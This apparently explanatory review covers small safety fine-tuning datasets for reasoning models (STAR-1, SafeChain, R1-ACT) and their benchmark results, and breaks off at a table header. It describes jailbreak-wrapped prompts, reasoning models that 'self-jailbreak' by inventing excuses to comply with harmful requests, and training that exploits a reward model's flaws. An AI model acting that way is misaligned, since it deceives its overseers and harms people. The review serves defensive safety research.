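# Small Safety Fine-Tuning Datasets for Reasoning Models: What About a Thousand Examples Can and Cannot Achieve

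## Why reasoning models need safety training, and where the idea of a small dataset comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, along with six smaller, freely downloadable models trained to imitate it. These R1-distilled models are far better at competition mathematics than ordinary chat models of their size, but they also comply with many harmful requests that those chat models refuse.

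Fixing this takes further training, and researchers disagree about how much. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) reported that 1,000 carefully filtered examples achieve most of the safety improvement with almost no loss of reasoning ability. Later papers argue variously that ten examples work nearly as well, that the loss of reasoning ability is greater than it first appeared, or that examples alone do not make a model robustly safe.

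### How DeepSeek built R1 and its smaller copies

DeepSeek describes the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Most of it is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each question the model writes a group of 16 responses, a program marks every final answer right or wrong, and response *i* with reward $r_i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

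Training then makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The reward depends on the final answer and some aspects of format and language, but not on whether the trace is harmful. The problems come from mathematics, code, science and logic.

Safety enters at the end. In a last stage of 1,700 steps DeepSeek added general prompts, 12,000 of them about harmlessness, and scored the responses with a separate model that had learned from 106,000 examples with "safe" or "unsafe" labels. It did this only in the final 400 steps, because it found that longer training against a scoring model can teach the trained model to exploit the scorer's flaws. DeepSeek itself rates the result as moderately safe. On its in-house test 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe. When DeepSeek wrapped the same questions in jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer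 from a model that would refuse the plain request, the share rose to 85.9%. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, went from 17.6% to 36.4%. (These figures leave out the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.)

The six smaller models did not get even this much. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means training a student model on responses that a teacher model has written. The method is supervised fine-tuning: the student sees a prompt *x* and a written response *y*, and training adjusts its weights to make that response more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising

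$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a reasoning model, *y* contains both the trace and the answer. In mathematics and code, the trace is usually much longer than the answer, so the student mostly learns to reproduce a way of working through problems.

DeepSeek trained its six student models on 804,745 examples. About 395,000 are mathematics, 211,000 are code, and 178,000 are "general" examples, which include writing, factual questions and role-play. There is no safety category. The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint that DeepSeek saved before the stage that rewarded harmlessness. The students got no reinforcement learning of their own. Five of them started as base models, without the later tuning that teaches a chat model to refuse. The largest, at 70 billion parameters, started from an instruction-tuned model.

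Most models in the family comply with harmful requests because they had little training in refusing them. The general training data may well include some refusals, since the student models do turn down a fair number of requests, but it was not designed to teach refusal.

### Measuring refusal

To put a number on this, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful prompts and let a judge model label each response as safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of responses that the judge calls safe, and the harmful-response rate is the remainder. These tests recur throughout the literature:

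- StrongREJECT: plain requests for forbidden content, 313 of them in the version that Wang and colleagues use.
- JBB-Behaviors: 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench project.
- WildChat: prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots.
- WildJailbreak: harmful requests inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play or a cover story.
- HarmBench: harmful requests that include copyright violations and requests that depend on a supplied context.
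- BeaverTails: a large collection of harmful questions, which comes with a judge model of its own.
- XSTest: harmless questions that merely sound dangerous (how to kill a Python process, for example) beside truly unsafe ones, as a check on over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues ran the first four on R1-distilled models and on the instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, with Meta's Llama-Guard as the judge. Safety rates in percent, instruction-tuned model first and R1-distilled model second:

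| Model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 92.3 / 18.2 | 60.4 / 53.2 | 81.6 / 35.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 95.5 / 36.1 | 57.2 / 50.0 | 80.7 / 45.4 |
| Llama 8B | 99.0 / 59.1 | 73.2 / 53.2 | 85.0 / 55.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 99.0 / 68.4 | 66.0 / 60.0 | 86.5 / 64.5 |

The average gap shrinks from 46 points at the smallest of these four sizes to 22 at the largest. Most of the gap is in refusing plain harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, the Qwen chat models were already weak, and the distilled models are only six or seven points worse. Restoring a distilled model to the level of its chat counterpart would therefore still leave it open to many jailbreaks.

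Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they use different judges and show them different parts of the model's output. In *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 without its external filter scores 58.0 on HarmBench when the reasoning trace is hidden from the judge and 35.0 when it is shown. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak performance on the benchmark to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics, which many readers would not consider dangerous. DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual judge, a 13-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o after finding the smaller model unreliable.

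### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Missing safety training cannot fully explain why reasoning models give harmful answers, since some started from chat models that did refuse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested two such models on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen model they both started from, which has 32 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts. After reasoning training on small sets of worked solutions that included nothing about safety, the figure was 60.4% for s1.1-32B and 29.5% for LIMO-32B. The paper lists DeepSeek's 32B distillation, at 50.7%, as a third case with the same starting point. According to DeepSeek's own records, however, that model started from the base version of Qwen, so it is better evidence that some models never learned to refuse than that reasoning training made them stop refusing.

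The same paper prints a mild example of what goes wrong. When someone asks for the "f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B treats the request as a vocabulary puzzle and generates hundreds of words of reasoning, going through candidates until one fits. The printed part of the trace contains no reasoning about whether to answer.

The most recent close look at the effect comes from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They took instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them on 10,000 reasoning examples in mathematics, code and general problem-solving, none of them harmful. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and trains a small correction to it:

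$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Here *r* is 16 and *d* is 3,584, the width of the 7B model, so the correction to a square matrix has about 115,000 trainable numbers, compared with 12.8 million in the matrix itself.

Even this light training raised the rate of harmful responses to HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts, from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the reasoning trace, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. Its verdicts were consistent, though not necessarily correct. When Zhu and colleagues had it score three sets of responses six times each, only four or five verdicts in 300 changed.

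They then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activations. A probe for whether the prompt was harmful stayed almost perfect after training, at 0.98. A probe for whether the model would refuse fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. This somewhat overstates the result, because the trained models still avoided a harmful answer on at least three quarters of the prompts. The first probe's task was also easy, because it involved separating HEx-PHI prompts from everyday instructions, which differ in many ways besides harmfulness. The finding still matters for small datasets, because if the distinction between harmful and harmless survives inside the model, safety training only has to reconnect it to refusal. That ought to take fewer examples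 than teaching the distinction from scratch.

Training on harmless reasoning data can weaken refusal, sometimes badly, but it does not always do so, and nobody can yet predict when it will. Two runs on a 14B Qwen model left it slightly safer. The same kind of training also made Google's Gemma 3 4B safer, reducing harmful responses from 12.7% to 5.0%, and did the same for Ministral 3 3B. Training the 3B Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset raised its harmful response rate only to 12.7%, and its reasoning scores got worse.

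### Less is more: style, skill and refusal

The hope that a thousand examples might be enough predates reasoning models and goes back to *LIMA* (2023), whose title stands for "less is more for alignment". *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses, without any reinforcement learning. The prompts were diverse, and the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The paper proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

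The superficial alignment hypothesis is right about style but should be treated with caution beyond that. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that require several lookups. The task-trained models did far better at the tasks. But when GPT-4o compared the mathematics answers side by side, it preferred those from the LIMA-trained model, even though many were wrong. This is a concern for safety evaluations that use a judge model, because the judge can reward a response for merely looking good.

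Two papers from early 2025 applied the idea to reasoning skill. In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained on them with their reasoning traces. Both papers reported large gains in competition mathematics. Huang and colleagues independently tested the later s1.1 model. It solved 12 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, while the Qwen model it was trained from solved 5. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 40.4% for the Qwen model and 55.6% for DeepSeek's distillation, which used 800,000 examples.

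Qwen had probably already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the thousand worked solutions taught it to work at length and check its work, since so few examples are unlikely to teach a model mathematics from scratch. Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this makes reasoning another kind of surface pattern. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of alignment lies in a small set of stylistic tokens but argues that reasoning ability may go deeper.

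A model can learn the wording of a refusal from very few examples because refusals are so formulaic. Judging when to refuse is harder, since a question about household chemicals may come from a poisoner or a worried parent. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training mix, to ordinary instruction data, and the LLaMA models became much safer. With too many such examples, however, the models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

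*LIMO* and *s1* encourage the idea of a small safety dataset without showing that it works. Marking answers is enough to catch wrong solutions in mathematics, but testing safety also requires harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety rate. In the s1.1 result, about a thousand examples were enough to raise the model's harmful-response rate from 16.7% to 60.4%. If so few examples can undo a refusal habit, it is reasonable to hope that a similar number can restore it, but also to worry that another thousand will undo it again.

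### Two direct forerunners

*Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, began the attempt to teach the judgement as well as the wording. The method starts with written safety policies for different categories of request. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy and writes a trace that applies the policy to the case. A judge model, also given the policy, filters out poor responses. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining responses with the policy removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning follows, again with a judge that is given the policy.

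This is what later papers mean by deliberative reasoning. The model recalls a written rule in its trace and works out what the rule implies for the request. Outsiders could not reproduce the method. Wang and colleagues object that the data are proprietary, that earlier work did not provide concrete policies for others to train on, and that the two-stage training is expensive.

SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues released in early 2025, is open and much simpler. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak's training data and had a teacher model, the 70B R1 distillation, answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, and picked one response at random. That left about 40,000 examples, each with a full reasoning trace. The process uses no written policy, so the traces contain whatever reasons the teacher produced. The filter also discards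 the prompts that the teacher sometimes answered unsafely, which are plausibly the most useful ones for training a student.

STAR-1 combined the written policies of the first project with the open teacher model of the second, and its dataset is one-fortieth the size of SafeChain's.

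## The case for a thousand curated examples

SafeChain caused little loss of general ability, but Wang and colleagues thought it did not make reasoning models safe enough. They wanted safer models without the resources that OpenAI's method requires. The success of *LIMO* and *s1* in mathematics led them to suppose that about a thousand examples would be enough for safety too.

Their claim comes with conditions. A thousand examples should be enough if the prompts cover many kinds of harm, if every reasoning trace works from a written rule, and if a strict filter has thrown out everything mediocre. Meeting those conditions took far more effort than the training did. For each example in the final dataset, they had collected about 530 prompts:

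| Stage | Examples left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from 18 sources | 529,816 | |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 40,961 | 7.7% |
| Top marks on all three quality criteria | 2,368 | 5.8% |
| Balancing across sources and kinds of harm | 1,000 | 42% |

### Half a million prompts, mostly repeats

The 18 sources are public datasets. WildJailbreak supplied 261,000 prompts and BeaverTails 185,100, together 84% of the raw collection, while several other sources have only 100 prompts each. Wang and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary in origin as well as content, because earlier research had found that varied training data helps models with unfamiliar tasks. So the collection includes prompts written by people, prompts generated by language models, and prompts made by inserting harmful requests into fixed templates. They call all 529,816 prompts harmful, but WildJailbreak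 also contains harmless ones.

Three passes removed repeated prompts. The first looked for runs of consecutive words shared by two prompts. The length of the run varied from five to eight words, with shorter runs (and so a stricter test) for large or low-quality sources.

The second pass compared vocabulary. It turned each prompt into a list of word weights by a standard formula called TF-IDF, under which a word counts for more if it is frequent in the prompt and rare elsewhere:

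$$w(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here tf(*t*, *d*) is how often word *t* occurs in prompt *d*, *N* is the number of prompts, and $n_t$ is the number of prompts that contain the word. "Ransomware" therefore gets a high weight and "how" gets almost none. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights. It is 0 if the prompts share no words and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. When two prompts had a similarity of about 0.6 or higher, one of them was removed.

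The first two passes would not match "How do I pick a lock?" with "What is the way to open a door without its key?" because the questions share almost no words. For the third pass, a small neural network converted each prompt into a vector representing its meaning, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. Wang's group also ran all three passes against the test prompts to keep near-copies of them out of the training data.

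This stage removed more than nine in ten prompts, mainly because public safety datasets overlap heavily. At least five of the 18 sources draw on the same collection of red-team prompts (prompts that people write to provoke bad answers) from the AI company Anthropic, and one source samples from BeaverTails, which is itself on the list. The half-million figure therefore overstates the pool of available material, since STAR-1's 1,000 examples were selected from about 41,000 distinct prompts.

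### Written rules for eight kinds of harm

Wang and colleagues read the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, along with several research taxonomies, and settled on eight categories of harm: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They wrote a short policy for each category, with an objective of one or two sentences followed by three rules.

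The rules also specify what help the model can give. Under the violence policy, it must refuse to help plan an attack but may explain historical battles. Under the crime policy, it may describe how famous hackers worked in the past, so long as nobody could use the account as instructions. When someone mentions suicide, the model should withhold any method, answer with compassion and suggest a helpline. It can offer a summary of copyrighted text. If it is unclear whether a request is hateful, the model can ask what the request is for. Under the more cautious privacy policy, it must refuse if uncertain.

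GPT-4o then sorted the 41,000 prompts into these categories, and a prompt could fall into more than one. Prompts that fitted none went into a ninth class, "Other", which STAR-1 leaves out. That class was meant for harmless prompts that had slipped through and for requests on which reasonable people disagree, such as those about political topics that countries treat differently. The authors chose to train only on requests that nearly everyone would call harmful.

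This choice makes the examples clean but leaves much of the policies unused. A model learns little from a rule that permits discussing the history of hacking if almost every crime prompt in the data plainly asks for help with a crime. Unsurprisingly, the trained models also refused some harmless requests, and Wang's group later built a supplementary set of harmless examples to address this.

### How the policy gets into the trace

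DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses. It received each prompt with the relevant policy and instructions to analyse the request before answering, cite only the parts of the policy that applied, and decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply. It was also told to treat the policy as its own memory rather than something the user had supplied, and to keep the analysis out of the final answer.

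As in OpenAI's method, the policy then disappears from the training example. If *x* is the prompt, $\pi_k$ the policy for its category, *c* the trace and *a* the answer, the procedure is

$$(c,a) \sim p_{\text{R1}}(\,\cdot \mid x, \pi_k), \qquad \min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(c,a \mid x)$$

The procedure can use a teacher that is not very safe. R1 should behave considerably more safely when it is given a rule and told to apply it than it does unaided. The student then learns to behave as R1 does when given the rule. If R1 still misbehaves, the later filter should remove the result.

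One entry in the dataset starts with a request for help finding out where witnesses live or work, so that the user can harass or threaten them. In a trace of fewer than 150 words, R1 restates the request, describes it as serious and turns to the policies. It cites the first section of the harassment policy, which requires a refusal when a request involves attacking or threatening someone, and notes that the user has stated the intent openly. It considers adding a remark about other people's privacy and safety. It also considers offering some information or steering the user elsewhere, but rejects both because the whole request is about harassment. The answer is a short refusal with one sentence on why harassment is wrong and another on respecting people's privacy.

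The written harassment policy shows how R1 reached its answer. Its first rule is titled "Refusal or Redirection", which is why R1 considers steering the user elsewhere. The rule concerns requests to *write* hateful or harassing content, such as an insult, so R1 used a little judgement in sensibly extending it to finding a victim's address. The privacy policy fits the request at least as well, since it expressly covers finding someone's address, but R1 does not mention it. GPT-4o had probably classified the prompt only as harassment, in which case R1 was not given the privacy policy. The refusal opens with the exact sentence that the harassment policy offers as an example refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

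So the entry teaches a habit of stopping to consult rules, a rule, and a stock phrase together. A student model could learn little more than the phrase and still do well on a test that only checks whether it refuses.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to write a deceptive email that steals bank details. Before training on STAR-1, the model plans the opening, works out an excuse, considers whether the draft is too vague, then polishes it and provides it. Its trace never addresses whether to help. After training, the trace starts with the privacy policy and identifies the plan as a deception to obtain someone's financial information, and the model declines.

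### Keeping only perfect scores

GPT-4o next graded all 41,000 or so responses from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- Safety compliance: the trace and the answer are both helpful, honest and harmless.
- Policy relevance: the trace uses only the rules that apply, and uses what they contain. Naming a policy without explaining it earns 5 at most.
- Reasoning accuracy: the trace is logical and leads to the answer that follows it.

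Only responses that scored 10 on all three were kept, which left 2,368. In an illustration of the process, even a correct refusal to write the bank-details email would be removed, because it scores 9, 7 and 8.

Two of the three criteria assess the quality of the argument, so a safe refusal could fail because its trace cited one unnecessary rule. Under the scoring instructions, one or two such rules lower the relevance mark to 8. The authors justify this strictness with earlier work on reasoning, which found that the quality of training examples often matters more than their number. They could be this strict because they wanted so few examples. In a separate comparison, training on 1,000 examples with middling scores made models safer, but less so than training on the 1,000 with top scores. The authors take this as evidence that the filter matters.

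The three scores are not independent checks, though, since GPT-4o gives them all in a single reply. If it misreads a response, all three may well be wrong. GPT-4o also chose the category, which determined the policy that R1 had to apply and that GPT-4o then used to grade the result. The grading would therefore tend to miss a sorting error, and the witness example may be a mild case of this.

### Balancing the remainder

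A set of 2,368 is already small. The last cut, to 1,000, was for the sake of variety, because a few large sources and a few common kinds of harm still dominated. For any one example, let $p_s$ be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and $p_c$ the share that belong to the same harm category. The example's score is the product of the two:

$$P_{\text{discard}} = p_s\,p_c$$

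This holds only if both shares reach a threshold, one for sources and one for categories. If either share falls short, the score is zero and the example is safe from removal. Wang and colleagues do not define the thresholds. They are presumably average shares, which would be 1/18 (about 0.056) for the 18 sources and 1/8 (0.125) for the eight categories. The procedure computes $P_{\text{discard}}$ for every example, removes the one with the highest value, and repeats until 1,000 are left.

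Here is how that works with invented counts. Suppose that 2,000 examples remain, and take three of them:

| Example (invented) | From the same source | In the same category | $p_s$ | $p_c$ | $P_{\text{discard}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, large source | 600 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Crime, medium source | 200 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Self-harm, large source | 600 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |

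The crime prompt from the large source is removed first. The self-harm prompt comes from the same source but is protected, because its category has a below-average share of the examples. After one removal, the counts for the first row become 599 and 499 out of 1,999, and the value falls only slightly, to 0.0748, so another crime prompt from that source is probably removed next. If the source has enough crime prompts and no other group reaches a higher value, this continues until 286 have been removed. That leaves 214 crime prompts among 1,714 examples, just under one eighth, and the formula then protects the whole category.

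$P_{\text{discard}}$ measures how overrepresented an example's source and category are in the dataset. Despite its name, it is not really a probability, since nothing in the procedure is random. All crime prompts from the same source get the same score, so the formula determines which group to shrink but not which examples to remove from it. It also doesn't specify how to count a prompt that belongs to two categories. Neither gap is likely to matter much, because every candidate has already received the highest rating.

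The resulting set is spread more evenly across categories than the 41,000, but not uniformly. Filtering for quality came before balancing, so balancing could not add examples to categories that had few perfect ones.

### Forty steps of training

The training is brief by comparison. Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning and went through the 1,000 examples five times in batches of 128. Each pass takes eight batches, the last only partly full, which makes 40 updates. The limit of 8,192 tokens per example was high enough that none had to be shortened.

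The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rises to 0.00001 over the first two steps and then falls to zero along a cosine curve over the other 38. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia A5000 workstation graphics cards, a total of six GPU-hours, which almost any university laboratory could manage.

A rough calculation shows how little this training changes the model's weights. The optimiser, AdamW, scales its updates so that no single weight moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. Over the 40 steps, the learning rates add up to about 0.0002. Weights in models of this kind are typically a few hundredths in size, so most of them can change by around one percent at most. This does not guarantee that reasoning survives, because many small changes in the same direction can alter behaviour a great deal, and here they clearly do alter it. But it is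 reasonable to hope that reasoning will survive. If the model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as the probes of Zhu and colleagues suggest, small changes may be all it needs, and they leave less room for damage.

### What changed in the five models

The group trained five of DeepSeek's six distilled models and tested each before and after training on four sets of harmful prompts (1,033 in total) and five reasoning tests covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Each model gave one response per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the responses. GPT-4o had chosen the training data and Llama-Guard judged the safety tests, so the models were at least not trained to meet the standards of the same judge that later scored them.

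| Model | Safety rate before → after | Gain | Reasoning before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | +54.5 | 44.2 → 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | +47.9 | 60.4 → 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | +38.9 | 56.3 → 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | +31.1 | 70.2 → 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | +27.7 | 74.8 → 76.1 | +1.3 |

The abstract's "average 40% improvement" is the mean of the five gains:

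$$\frac{54.5 + 47.9 + 38.9 + 31.1 + 27.7}{5} = 40.0$$

These figures are in percentage points. The smallest model's safety rate rose by 54.5 points, a relative increase of about 150%. The reported 1.1% loss in reasoning is likewise the mean of the five changes in the last column, which range from −3.0 to +1.3 points. Wang and colleagues kept the same figures from the paper's first version in April 2025 to its publication in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

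The safety gains are much too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. On the smallest test, which has 100 prompts, chance might shift the score by five points either way, but the gains run from 38 to 77 points. The changes in reasoning scores are less certain. The reasoning average weights five tests equally, and one of them, the AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more or one fewer correct answer on it moves the average by two thirds of a point. The 32B model's improvement is therefore hard to take seriously, as are most of the losses.

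### Why larger models gain less

In the table, the gain falls steadily as model size increases, from 54.5 points to 27.7. Wang and colleagues call this a diminishing return and attribute it to larger models being safer to begin with, because they have had more comprehensive pretraining and alignment.

The part about pretraining is plausible, but the part about alignment fits these models poorly, because DeepSeek started all five from base models and added no safety training. The 32B distillation's higher refusal rate than the 1.5B one's must come mostly from pretraining, or from a greater capacity to learn from the occasional refusals in DeepSeek's general data.

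There is also a simpler way to look at the trend. A model that starts at 68.4% can gain at most 31.6 points, and the 32B model gained 27.7 of them. Counting harmful responses instead of safe ones, the rate fell from 64.2% to 9.7% for the 1.5B model and from 31.6% to 3.9% for the 32B model:

| Model | Harmful-response rate before → after | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2 → 9.7 | 85% |
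| Qwen 7B | 54.6 → 6.7 | 88% |
| Llama 8B | 44.3 → 5.4 | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5 → 4.4 | 88% |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6 → 3.9 | 88% |

On this measure, the benefit does not shrink as models get larger. The same 1,000 examples eliminated about seven eighths of the harmful responses in both a small model and one twenty times its size, across two model families. This result is more favorable to STAR-1 than the paper's own account.

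Results on the separate tests are consistent with this. On plain harmful requests, the larger models had less room to improve, and nearly all final scores at 7B and above were 98% or higher. On WildJailbreak, all five models started between 50% and 60% and gained between 32 and 40 points, with no sign that the gain declined with size.

### Safer than the chat models

Section by section the case so far concerns repair, that is, bringing distilled models back to where ordinary chat models already were. The strongest result in the paper goes further. Wang and colleagues compared their trained models with the instruction-tuned models of the same family and size, whose makers had put them through extensive safety training. In each cell the chat model comes first and the STAR-1 model second:

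| Model | Average safety rate | WildJailbreak only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 / 90.3 | 60.4 / 84.8 | 16.1 / 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 / 93.3 | 57.2 / 87.6 | 44.9 / 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 / 94.6 | 73.2 / 92.8 | 27.4 / 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.5 / 95.6 | 66.0 / 92.8 | 44.4 / 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 88.0 / 96.1 | 69.6 / 93.6 | 51.2 / 76.1 |

The STAR-1 models outscore the chat models in every comparison, by 8 to 13 points on safety and 12 to 28 points on reasoning. They also keep most of the reasoning gains from distillation. Choosing between a chat model and a distilled one no longer seems to require a trade-off between safety and ability.

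About two thirds of the safety advantage comes from WildJailbreak. The chat models already refused nearly all plain requests, which left little room for improvement, but they often complied when a request was hidden in role-play or a cover story. A model that reasons first has an obvious advantage on such prompts because it can work out what the user is really asking for before it replies. The WildJailbreak result is the best evidence that STAR-1 teaches something beyond a stock refusal, but it is weakened by the fact that WildJailbreak is also the largest source of the raw training prompts.

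The comparison also favours STAR-1 because none of the four tests penalises a model for refusing too much. Companies that train chat models have to weigh safety against helpfulness, and may accept some harmful responses in order to answer more legitimate questions. A higher safety rate can therefore reflect better judgement, a lower threshold for refusing, or both.

After training, the models still gave unsafe responses 8% to 13% of the time on WildChat, the test closest to ordinary use. For this test, the group picked the real conversations that OpenAI's moderation system scored as most toxic. The three largest models did worse on it than on any other safety test. The models of 7B and above gave unsafe responses to at most 2% of the plain requests in the two tests written by researchers. Requests from real users are apparently harder to handle safely than requests written for a test, at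 least for a model trained on tidy requests with an obvious right answer.

The comparison with SafeChain is the most direct test of whether careful selection can replace volume. On the two smallest models, where Wang and colleagues tried both datasets, training on STAR-1 gave an average safety rate about 21 points higher than training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. The datasets also differ in their prompts, teacher and filter, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap, though this matters little to someone who only wants to choose between them.

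All of this is open to inspection, unlike OpenAI's policies and training data. UCSC-VLAA, the group's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has published the 1,000 examples, the 41,000 from which they came, 915 harmless examples intended to reduce over-refusal, and the five trained models. Other researchers can repeat the training, try a different filter, or train on far fewer than 1,000 examples.

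## The case that a handful of examples is enough

A thousand examples were enough for STAR-1, but its results do not show that all of them were needed. Several groups have since argued that most were not. In their view, a model can already tell which requests are harmful, because pretraining exposed it to a great deal of text about crime, poisons and fraud, and about what people think of them. On this view, safety training only has to make the model use this knowledge before it starts on the task, and a few examples might do that as well as many.

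Zhu and colleagues used probes and found that the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts remained intact after reasoning training, which fits this view. If the view is right, the written policies and strict filter used to build STAR-1 had very little benefit.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, tested the idea by asking the models. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and asked R1-distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters whether each prompt had harmful intent. In a second test they made the model start its trace with a sentence that breaks off after "I think this instruction is", and read off the scores *z* that it gave to "harmful" and "benign" as the next word:

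$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{harmful}}}}{e^{z_{\text{harmful}}} + e^{z_{\text{benign}}}}$$

They summarised the result as an AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher *p* than a random harmless one. On both tests, the distilled models did about as well as ordinary chat models of similar size. Yet the distilled models complied with roughly 80% of harmful requests.

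*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports a similar result for a wider range of reasoning models, which labelled the StrongREJECT prompts "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because StrongREJECT contains only harmful prompts, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100%. The test by In and colleagues does include harmless prompts, but only 50.

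The traces are more convincing evidence. Yong and Bach noticed that reasoning models often generate their own justifications for complying with harmful requests, without any trickery from the user. They call this self-jailbreaking. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' card details from a shop, for example, a model may describe the user as a security professional testing the shop's defences, then comply. In more than 85% of such cases, the trace also identifies the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1 for the usual excuses ("maybe the user", "hypothetical", "fiction") and found none, so the behaviour does not come directly from the training examples. Self-jailbreaking appears in 20% to 60% of successful harmful requests, depending on the model, so it is only part of the problem.

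They also intervened inside s1.1-7B. From the chat model it descends from, they extracted a direction *v* in the internal activations that corresponds to judging a prompt harmful. Right after the sentence in which s1.1-7B made its excuse, they added some of that direction to the activation *h* at every layer *l*:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha_l v_l$$

The model refused more often as α increased. So in this model, a strong enough signal that a request is harmful still leads to refusal, but the excuse weakens that signal.

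A plain instruction has some of the same effect. When In and colleagues put a sentence before each request telling the model to decide whether it was harmful before responding, compliance with harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 54.6% for the 7B model and from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8B one. This was a larger reduction than training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples produced. Both models still complied more than half the time, so a reminder in the prompt does not reliably make them use whatever they know about harm.

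### R1-ACT: a verdict before the work starts

In and colleagues therefore trained the model to make the check in its reasoning trace. R1-ACT has 859 harmful and 100 harmless examples, though the paper reports 900 and 100. Every trace has three steps.

Each trace begins by restating the problem, using the opening sentence of a trace generated by the 70B R1 distillation. Then comes a one-sentence verdict, written by GPT-4o, that begins "I think this instruction is" and gives a reason. If the verdict is "harmful", the trace ends with a stock statement that no further consideration is necessary. These examples omit the answer because leaving it out did no damage in pilot runs. If the verdict is "not harmful", the trace goes on to solve the problem, and the example includes a full answer.

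The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain. They contain no policy for the model to recall and no weighing of options. Training the 8B model with a memory-saving form of LoRA took 90 minutes on one graphics card.

The results depend on the judge. In and colleagues scored every model twice, once by having Llama 3.1 8B decide whether the response complied with the request and once by having GPT-4o decide whether it was unsafe. Both columns are averages over JBB-Behaviors, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, in percent, and lower is better:

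| R1-distilled model | Complied: untrained / STAR-1 / R1-ACT | Unsafe: untrained / STAR-1 / R1-ACT |
|---|---|---|
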